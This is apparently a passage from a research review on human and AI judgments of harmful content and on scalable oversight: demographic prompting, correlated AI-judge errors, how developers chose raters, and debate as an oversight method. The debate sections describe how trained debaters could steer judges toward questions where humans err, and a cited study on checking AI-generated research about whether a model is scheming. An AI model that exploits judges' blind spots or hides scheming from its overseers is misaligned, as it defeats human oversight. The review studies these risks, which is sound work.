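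Testing a model only against a whole pool of raters can hide a poor match with one group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether a model preserves the signal that a pool of raters shares. On the smaller part of DICES, four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models, failed for Latinx raters.

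Amin and colleagues found that reasoning first could make models worse at predicting a group's answer, because they drifted towards applying a general standard of toxicity instead.

### Predicting what each culture finds harmful

The human data from Saakyan and colleagues suggested that about 10% of items are culturally sensitive. The researchers also tested whether models could predict if a majority of raters in each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe, using 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and the larger part of DICES. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on human labels, and prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to answer as raters from each quadrant.

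They compared the models with a rule that answers "unsafe" every time. If a share p of the items are unsafe, this rule has an F1 score of

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

When 60% of items are unsafe, as in the traditional, survival quadrant of D3, the rule scores 0.75 even though it ignores the items' content. The models beat the rule on DICES and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. For two of those quadrants, every model did about as well as the rule or worse.

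Some of these failures may come from the human labels. A quadrant is counted even if only three of its raters labeled an item, so its recorded majority could easily have gone the other way with different people. The test can't distinguish a model that misjudges a culture's views from one that predicts them better than three raters did.

Models did somewhat better at finding items that people should check. Gemma learned to tell culturally sensitive comments in D3 from comments that every quadrant considered safe, with an F1 of 0.72. The test contained equal numbers of each, so flagging everything would have scored 0.67.

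Even this small improvement could save work. Suppose the model catches 72% of sensitive comments and wrongly flags 28% of safe ones, which gives an F1 of 0.72. If 11% of a collection is sensitive and the rest is clearly safe, the model would flag about a third of the collection, and that third would contain 72% of the sensitive comments, compared with about 33% in a random sample of the same size. But the developer needs labels from several cultures to train such a model, because models trained only to separate safe from unsafe comments did not learn to find the sensitive ones.

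### Telling a model whom to imitate

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested demographic prompting on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were. For each text, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave to each of five answers and compared it with the answers of real raters from the group:

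similarity = 1 − distance / 4

The distance is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In one example, four women rated a comment complaining about men telling women what to do with their bodies. Two called it "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. A Llama model told to answer as a woman gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Because the model predicted near-agreement where the women had split, the distance was about 1.3 steps and the similarity was 0.67.

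Twelve of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests, as with chatbots. Adding a demographic profile brought five of these closer to the group's ratings, left two unchanged and moved five further away. On average, the profiles improved the match for white people, men, and people with a college degree or no more than a high-school education, but worsened it for Black and Asian people, women, and people with a graduate degree.

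Similarity fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for both Asian raters and women, and 0.087 for Black women. The table shows how far each group's actual offensiveness ratings differed from the average rater's, and how far the profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from average | Shift caused by the profile |
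|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

An accurate profile would give the same number in both columns. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling a model to answer as a woman made it rate comments as noticeably more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles activate a stereotype about who takes offence. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones did. Profiles helped 10 of the 11 models without instruction tuning, so the tuning may be a cause of the problem.

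The real differences are uncertain because they come from POPQUORN, which had too few raters to measure small differences between groups precisely. But *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found demographic prompting unreliable, including for people over 50, whom a developer might particularly want to ask about the password joke.

Describing the person in more detail usually doesn't help either. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried every combination of attributes on five tasks, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On toxicity, where the data recorded eight attributes, no model agreed best with human raters when the prompt included all eight, and four of the five did best with one to three. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation, and Gemma did best with the importance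 of religion alone.

Demographic information was less useful on other tasks. Four of the five models judged politeness best without it, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. One exception was DeepSeek, which judged sentiment best when given five attributes together.

Part of the pattern for toxicity arises because the number of possible prompts depends on how many attributes are used. There are 56 ways to choose three attributes out of eight but only one way to use all eight, and the best of 56 prompts will usually beat a single prompt even if the number of attributes makes no difference. But this can't explain why agreement was already lower with four attributes than with three, since there are 70 ways to choose four.

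### Whose views do unprompted models match?

A model with no demographic profile still matches some groups of raters better than others. Occhipinti and colleagues found that most models were closer to white raters than to Black or Asian raters, and that all were closest to college-educated raters. The models matched men and women about equally. For instruction-tuned models, the average gap in similarity between white and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19% of the answers by one step on the five-point scale.

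In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used a different method to look for the human raters nearest to a model. They tested four small Llama and Qwen models on four datasets and scored how badly each model's prediction fitted each human rating. They summarised each rater in D3 by the quartiles of that rater's scores. The "ghost annotator" is the same summary for the model, calculated only from items where the model chose a label that no human rater had chosen.

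The researchers then identified the quarter of D3 raters closest to the ghost annotator. If a person's group made no difference, about 25% of every group would be in that quarter. When they built the ghost annotator from the other three datasets, the share was about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, the highest of ten groups, and 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the lowest. The results were almost identical for all four models. Lai and colleagues attribute this similarity to similar gaps in the text the models were trained on.

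This is weak evidence of a bias. With 169 young men from sub-Saharan Africa in the group, chance alone would often move the figure by three points. When the researchers built the ghost annotator from D3 itself, the closest group varied between models. The near-identical results could also mean that three quartiles are too coarse a summary to tell the models apart.

An apparent demographic preference can have other causes too. Alipour and colleagues analysed 219,359 ratings to see when a model gave the same label as a human rater. A regression predicting this agreement from gender, ethnicity and dataset had a pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much a regression explains, of only 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added how much raters disagreed about the text, how readily each rater took offence, and how closely the rater agreed with others in the same group. They also added the rater's own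 label, which accounted for some of the increase.

Most of the demographic patterns were inconsistent across datasets. For instance, the models' labels were closer to women's in four datasets and to men's in the fifth. The only ethnic gap that appeared in all five was between white and Black raters. Black raters' odds of matching a model were 7% lower than white raters', and 11% lower after controlling for the other factors. The same controls reduced the gap between white and Asian raters by about a quarter. With an 11% gap in odds, a model that matches 60% of white raters' labels would match about 57% of labels from otherwise similar Black raters. This difference is small compared with the disagreement among individuals.

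### How strict are AI judges?

Rasch measurement separates how strict a rater is from how hateful the comments are. Sachdeva and Boudol used it to place nine AI models on the scale they had built from human ratings. All nine had a lower threshold than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. The thresholds ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. When a person with a threshold of 0 is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, GPT-5.4 would choose the one indicating more hate 54% of the time and Llama 78%. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, so the gap may be narrowing.

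The models readily applied the general label "hate speech", but they said less readily than people that a comment dehumanised a group or called for genocide. For example, one comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. Every model also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general threshold would predict.

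Even the models' consistency depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers.

The table shows agreement on 70 reference comments. The last column is the average weighted kappa between each model and the median human answer.

| Question | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Models with median person |
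|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Attack or defence | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Humiliation | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Inferior status | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did on every question except genocide. On whether a comment was hate speech, the models' agreement with one another was among the highest in the table, but their agreement with the median person was the lowest. This question had three possible answers instead of five, which may explain part of the difference.

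High agreement can also hide a misuse of the scale. It should take a more hateful comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "disagree" to "neither". The models' answers about violence did not follow that order, even though their alpha was 0.76.

### Why agreement among AI judges is weak evidence

If nine copies of a model always give the same answers, their alpha is 1 whether those answers are right or wrong. Agreement among judges is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they could have erred independently.

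In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how often AI judges made the same errors when choosing the better of two replies. They formed juries by sampling one model several times. The correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by about 8 percentage points if they treated the votes as independent, but by under 1 point if they accounted for the correlation. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent voters would have.

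In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it differed from their majority. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors were independent. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single model's was 71.8%.

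Amin and colleagues give a formula for the expected squared error when k judges' estimates are averaged:

expected squared error = b² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k

Here b is the average error that all the judges share, V is the variance of each judge's remaining error, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. The last two terms add up to the variance of the panel's average. Adding judges reduces only the last term.

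Suppose nine AI judges estimate what share of people would object to the dementia joke. They have no shared bias, and each is typically off by 15 percentage points, so V is 15² = 225. With independent errors, the variance of their average would be 225 / 9 = 25, and the typical error 5 points. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.391, the variance is

0.391 × 225 + 0.609 × 225 / 9 ≈ 103

The typical error is then about 10 points, and even an unlimited number of judges couldn't reduce it below 9.4. If every judge also tended to overestimate objections by 10 points, the nine-judge panel's typical error would be about 14 points.

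Dividing V by the panel's variance gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's panel, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. For human raters on the same questions, it is 5.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an effective number of 3.5 for ten judges, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

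Mixing model families can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel of 21 judges beat every individual judge, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

None of these panels judged harmful content, so the correlations for it may be higher or lower. But the nine models in the Rasch study all differed from the median person in the same direction. Developers can't remove that shared error by averaging the models' answers, or detect it by checking whether the models agree. If they rely on AI judges, they therefore still have to collect human ratings for some of the same items, from enough people in each group to notice when the models are wrong about that group.

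## What does scalable oversight assume about its overseers' values?

Proposals for scalable oversight mostly assume that a question has a right answer, which a human judge would recognise with enough help. This is reasonable when the question is whether a program contains a bug. But two people can know every relevant fact about the dementia joke and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it. Asking more people then shows how opinion divides but doesn't settle which side is right. How much this matters depends on why the developer wants human judgments.

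### What a rater's judgment is for

Coyne distinguishes three roles raters' judgments can play. Under extension, raters apply the developer's own standard to outputs the developer has no time to check, and the developer can overrule any label it disagrees with. Under evidence, raters know something the developer doesn't, so ignoring them would be irrational. They may know a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or show what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Under authority, raters have a right to decide, and the developer should follow their decision even if it thinks they are wrong.

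Coyne argues that a group of raters can have authority, much like a small legislature, if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Being hired as a rater does not by itself give anyone authority.

The table applies Coyne's roles to the password joke, with invented questions.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What disagreement means |
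|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | "Does this break our policy on age stereotypes?" | Someone has misapplied the policy |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Do jokes like this make older staff more likely to quit?" | Someone is mistaken |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Opinion may be divided, which is what the developer wants to know |
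| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Should the chatbot be allowed to tell this joke?" | The group needs a fair way to decide |

Some of these roles conflict. A developer can't give raters the final say and also remove the ones who disagree with it. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the developer's own standard is to follow the facts or the community's opinion. Evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are chosen at random.

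Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgment. A company can decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because no one else has a strong claim to decide that. Judging whether song lyrics are offensive requires evidence about community opinion, while setting rules about political controversies requires raters with authority. For the dementia joke, evidence about opinion would only produce the 70/30 split. Coyne says evidence can't settle a question when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists, so the developer or a group with authority has to decide.

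### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is a clear case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues state that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. They also chose raters partly for agreement with their own judgments. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked outputs, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers' labels on each task. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts, with a rough cut-off of 6 out of 7.

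The researchers also wanted a team that could recognise content offensive to many different groups. They couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Coyne sees a minor conflict between this criterion and the agreement test, on which candidates would have lost marks for noticing an insult that the researchers had missed.

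Screening did not produce an unusually uniform group. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who had not taken the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the held-out group and 72.4% of those made by raters in the training groups. This suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular raters, but all the raters were hired through the same two channels.

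Little is known about the raters, and only 19 of the roughly 40 answered a survey about themselves. Of those who answered, 53% were in Southeast Asia, 17% were in the United States, 75% were under 35, and about 90% had a degree, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers set their models' values. The review found no further information about raters for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

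To save money, OpenAI usually had only one rater label each comparison, and a single label can't show whether raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that several labels per item would help find cases where one model can't suit everyone, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when an output mainly affects a minority.

Anthropic did almost the opposite in Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. To collect judgments of harm, the researchers asked workers to provoke the model and then pick the more harmful of two replies. They chose workers for the quality and variety of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not screen them for agreement.

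The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 when there are two replies to choose from. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, and it would be if the workers were there to apply the researchers' judgment to more cases. If they were there to supply independent evidence, the low score could also mean that they had a different idea of harm from the researchers.

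Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but when they first reviewed their workers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. Twenty people is a small sample of public opinion. If 30% of the population objects to the dementia joke, the share who object among 20 randomly chosen people would typically differ from 30% by about 10 percentage points.

Coyne criticises Anthropic for keeping a chat channel with the workers, arguing that discussing hard cases would mix the researchers' judgments with the workers' own. This criticism seems weak, because Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems. Coyne's objection to vague instructions is stronger. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard, so their labels could mix company policy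 with personal opinion.

The role a developer claims for its raters also affects who takes the blame. If a company says the public decided what its chatbot may say, but hired only raters who agreed with its staff, it has kept control while appearing to share responsibility.

### Enforcing a rule the rater rejects

Suppose a company bans jokes about illnesses of old age, and one of its raters thinks the ban is prudish. Under extension, the rater's opinion doesn't matter as long as they apply the rule. Röttger and colleagues showed that raters with detailed guidelines can apply someone else's standard, but did not test whether people who object to a rule apply it as faithfully as people who support it.

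The closest evidence is about how people apply rules in general. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a ban on certain dogs in a block of flats and a code of conduct for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They used 2,000 images or comments for each rule.

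For each item, 20 people who hadn't seen the rule said whether each feature was present. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting any "yes" as a violation. Another 20 people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it and picked the features that justified their answer.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was larger for disputed items. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, 63% got significantly different verdicts from the two groups.

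Part of the difference could arise because people who described an item had three chances to say "yes". However, people who judged whether a rule was broken also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Their verdicts may have influenced those reports, since someone who has just said that no rule was broken has little reason to select a prohibited feature. But in a separate check, asking about the features before the verdict did not significantly change the verdicts. Explaining the purpose of the task to the people who described items didn't eliminate the difference either.

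Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, because a wrong accusation can hurt someone. The effect may be weaker for AI outputs, since a chatbot doesn't face consequences like a tenant losing a dog. Of the study's four kinds of material, comments are the most similar to chatbot replies, and only 3.5% of them got significantly different verdicts.

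The participants had no personal stake in these rules. A rater who considers a rule unjust has a reason to be lenient, and a screening test might not reveal that leniency. Suppose 85 of 100 test items are clear and 15 are borderline. A rater who agrees with the developer on every clear item but passes every borderline item the developer would flag still scores at least 85%, well above OpenAI's cut-off. If the developer relies on this rater mainly for difficult cases, nearly every label that matters could reflect the rater's view.

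### Letting the public write the rules

Developers can avoid relying on reluctant raters by having a language model apply the rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model compares outputs against them. Coyne points out that the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, but the model draws on its training text to decide what a principle means in a particular case. That text mixes moral reasoning with ordinary opinion.

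In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative, rather than the designers, writes the principles. The model's judgments then extend the group's views to individual outputs. This gives the principles a better claim to authority and is much cheaper than asking a representative sample about every output.

Writing a general principle doesn't remove the disagreement, though. Almost everyone might support a principle such as "Don't mock people for being ill", while 70% think the dementia joke respects it and 30% think it doesn't. Ross and colleagues found the same pattern with a ban on hate speech. If the group writes only the general principle, the model settles the disputed cases using an interpretation nobody voted on. The group would have to decide some of these cases itself, or at least review the model's decisions.

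Public rule-making also weakens accountability. Coyne notes that extension leaves responsibility for harm with the developer, while evidence and authority spread it more widely. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product responds, too. These arguments are convincing for tone and style, but they don't justify letting a few employees settle questions that deeply divide the public.

### What debate assumes about its judge

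Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed debate as an oversight method. In its example, two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a human judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to consider every argument about every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's answer.

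The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To show how powerful debate could be if honest debaters win, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a function H that answers yes or no:

| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| None | H(q) |
| One, by Alice | there is an x such that H(q, x) |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) |

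Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. With two statements, Alice wins if she can say something that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each additional statement can make harder questions answerable. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, ideal debaters can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. PSPACE includes questions that would take the judge an astronomical amount of time to answer alone, such as which move is best in a long board game.

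The proof assumes that H always gives the same answer to the same question and, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge, that it makes no mistakes. The judge in the holiday example similarly has one set of preferences. Two people travelling together, one who likes heat and one who hates it, may still want different destinations after the debaters have told them everything about both climates.

Using a panel of judges can even leave the debate without a winning answer. Suppose three judges choose between Alaska, Bali and Crete by majority vote:

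| Judge | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Alaska | Bali | Crete |
| Ben | Bali | Crete | Alaska |
| Cleo | Crete | Alaska | Bali |

Two of the three judges prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Crete, and two prefer Crete to Alaska. Whatever Alice proposes, Bob can name something that a majority prefers, so we can't tell from his victory whether her proposal was a good one. Irving and colleagues suggest using majority votes to correct for individual judges' biases. Voting may well help with that, but the problem here arises even though the panel isn't biased.

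Irving and colleagues left open whether debate works on moral questions when the judge is biased. They asked whether arguments could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments", and proposed tests on topics where people's unaided answers are prone to bias. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that only experiments with people could answer such questions. They proposed using people as the debaters too, because AI systems at the time couldn't debate well in ordinary language.

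One of their ideas builds on a study in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, varying only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. The name significantly affected the chance of a reply. In a debate about whether to call an applicant back, an argument based on the name might look obviously racist and put some judges off. This is a good test because most people agree that the name shouldn't affect the answer, whereas the dementia joke has no agreed answer to test judges against.

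Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. Debate could make verdicts fairer if the judge corrects a prejudice when someone points it out, but a judge who welcomes arguments for a prejudice would reward debaters for supplying more of them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and does harm below it, but they call this an intuition.

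They focus on the values of one person because even that problem is hard. They expect some disagreements between people to persist even with unlimited knowledge and time for reflection. They suggest choosing an action that is reasonable on every view or, if none exists, waiting while people deliberate. Waiting makes sense before an irreversible decision, such as giving an AI system control of a power grid. For the dementia joke, waiting favors the objectors, because the chatbot withholds the joke until everyone agrees.

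### Noise, mistakes and opposed values

A more realistic model of the judge allows for errors by treating a person's answer to each question as noisy, with some chance of a "yes" and some chance of a "no". The oversight method can repeat an important question several times and use the majority answer. The table shows how often the majority is right when answers are independent.

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
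|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Repetition removes the random errors in the top row, but it makes the wrong answer almost certain in the bottom row, where most people share the same mistake. Irving and Askell make this point using Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes.

Researchers can try to protect a debate against people's shared mistakes by assuming that such mistakes are rare. Suppose people are wrong about at most a small share, ε, of all questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. The rules could let Bob replace the human's answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If Alice still has a winning strategy, her argument works wherever the mistakes are.

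One difficulty is choosing which questions to use to measure the human error rate, ε. People might be wrong about only 1% of everyday questions, but if trained debaters learn to bring every debate to that 1%, the human answers that decide the debates would all be wrong.

It's also unclear how to find the right value of ε. Researchers can't count mistakes without knowing the correct answers, and scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers they don't know. They could give a sample of questions to teams of experts with much more time, which would help if the experts' answers were reliable. They could also raise ε until debate stops producing useful results and then lower it a little, but this finds the largest value of ε the method can tolerate, which may be smaller than people's real error rate.

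Even a small ε can defeat Alice's argument if it relies on human answers to only a few of millions of possible questions, and Bob chooses which answers to replace after seeing the topic. He can then replace exactly those answers. Alice needs an argument with enough independent support to survive the loss of any small part, and many true statements may not have one.

When people have opposed values, ε has no definite value until somebody chooses whose answers are correct. People who accept the dementia joke would say that 30% of the answers about it are mistaken, while people who object would say 70%. The top row of the table applies here too: if 70% of people accept the joke, a panel of 101 will almost certainly accept it, just as the panel would almost certainly get a factual question right if each member had a 70% chance of answering correctly. The votes look the same in both cases. Asking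 a thousand raters would measure the split to within about three percentage points, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

The handicap could also keep the method from favoring one group. If Bob may replace the answers to every question on which two groups disagree, Alice can win only with an argument that holds under either group's answers. But if the dispute about the joke depends on such a question, neither "the joke is harmful" nor "the joke is harmless" could win, and the developer would still have to decide what the chatbot does.

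In *Cognitive Science*, its research agenda on human supervision, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) openly states the usual assumption that outputs have a true quality which people could know in theory, even if they can't see it immediately. AISI then asks whether supervision would improve if developers pooled several raters' answers, gave more weight to confident answers or let raters discuss an output first.

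Confidence weighting and discussion could be good ways to find a fact, but their results mean something different when values differ. Suppose the 70% who accept the dementia joke have an average confidence of 3 out of 10, and the 30% who object have an average of 8. Weighted by confidence, acceptance scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and objection scores 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the minority wins. That may be sensible if confidence reflects how badly people would be hurt. But it may also reflect how dogmatic they are, and neither makes them more accurate. Agreement after discussion is ambiguous too, because it may come from better reasons or from social pressure.

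### When a verdict rests on ten value judgments

Difficult tasks often involve several value judgments. Suppose an AI system drafts rules for a care home's waiting list. To approve them, a judge has to decide how much weight to give to pain, loneliness, the strain on relatives, time already spent waiting and six other considerations. Suppose also that two groups of people agree on each of these ten judgments 90% of the time, and that the judgments are independent. The chance that they agree on all ten is

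0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

They therefore disagree about at least one point 65% of the time.

| Agreement on each judgment | Agree on all 5 | Agree on all 10 | Agree on all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A disagreement about one point doesn't always change the verdict. Suppose one group approves of a draft on all ten points, and a second group has a 10% chance of disagreeing on each point, independently of the others. If approval requires all ten points, the second group will reject the draft 65% of the time. If seven are enough, it will approve the draft about 99% of the time. An oversight method that lets good points compensate for bad ones is much less sensitive to differences in values than one that rejects a draft for a single fault. For serious harms, however, a developer may want a single fault to be enough for rejection.

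The judgments may not be independent either. If all ten depend on one underlying value, such as how much the old should give way to the young, the groups will agree on everything 90% of the time and on nothing the other 10%. Complete agreement is then more common, but any disagreement is much larger.

Debate could make the problem worse, because it follows a single line of argument that the debaters choose. Suppose again that one group would approve of the draft on all ten points and that one fault is enough to reject it. If the judge comes from the other group, the debater who opposes the draft only has to find one point that this judge disapproves of, and such a point exists 65% of the time. If the debaters are skilled enough to find it, judges from the two groups will reach opposite verdicts on 65% of such drafts, although they differ on only 10% of the individual points.

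### When breaking a task down still helps

Many scalable oversight methods divide a hard task into smaller ones that a person can judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine whether this would work for checking AI-generated safety research. They point out that existing methods assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but in practice experts will still disagree on some subtasks. Their example is deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a more capable model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal.

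Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking a task down is still useful if it is easier for people to judge each part correctly than to judge the whole. Whether this is true of safety research is an open question. For the dementia joke, a judge could separately ask whether the user plans to tell it at work, whether the joke makes fun of the grandfather or of the situation, and how many colleagues are likely to have a relative with dementia. Debate could help answer these questions, and it might resolve some of the original disagreement if people had pictured different situations. The judges would still have to weigh one person's amusement against another's distress, but they would know that they disagreed about how to do this.

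In an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, verdicts calculated from people's descriptions were stricter than the verdicts people gave directly. An overseer who combines judges' answers to small questions into a verdict may therefore enforce a harsher rule than the judges would have chosen. Asking some judges for an overall verdict as well would reveal the difference.

Combining the parts is also hard when they share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. If the papers all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they are like AI judges that share errors, and together they provide less evidence than ten independent papers would. Existing oversight methods have no good way to account for this. Experts trained in the same tradition may share values as well as theories.

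Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project in which researchers comparing summaries agreed only about 73% of the time, and summaries are much easier to judge than safety research. But experts eventually settle many factual disputes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. In safety research, correction may come too late, because an overconfident verdict could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

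More evidence would help with only the factual part of a dispute about safety. Suppose a debate convinces two experts that a new model has a 2% chance of scheming. One thinks 2% is low enough to justify releasing a model that could speed up medical research, and the other thinks no company should take such a risk with other people's lives. They now disagree only about whether the risk is acceptable, so another experiment that confirms the 2% won't resolve their disagreement. In Coyne's terms, they have run out of evidence, and the decision belongs to whoever has the authority to set the acceptable risk.

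## Does debate still work when judges start from different beliefs?

Debate has helped people with opposing beliefs reach correct answers, raising their accuracy by 7 points in one experiment and 16 in another. But these people disagreed about facts. The closest experiments on values either used an AI judge or measured agreement instead of accuracy, so they can't show whether debate would improve people's judgments in cases like the dementia joke.

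### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges had to say whether claims about the disease were true. The researchers used 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers.

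In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. The study included 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
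|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The difference was smaller for sceptics because consultancy made them more accurate, while it made mainstream judges less accurate. This contrast in how the groups responded to consultancy could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

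Consultancy did badly because judges tended to believe the consultant. They ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it, but in only 37% when the consultant argued against it. When the consultant disagreed with a judge, the judge switched to the consultant's answer in about 60% of sessions, which seems to contradict Rahman and colleagues' statement that such consultants often met resistance. In a debate, a second AI system can challenge a wrong argument. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

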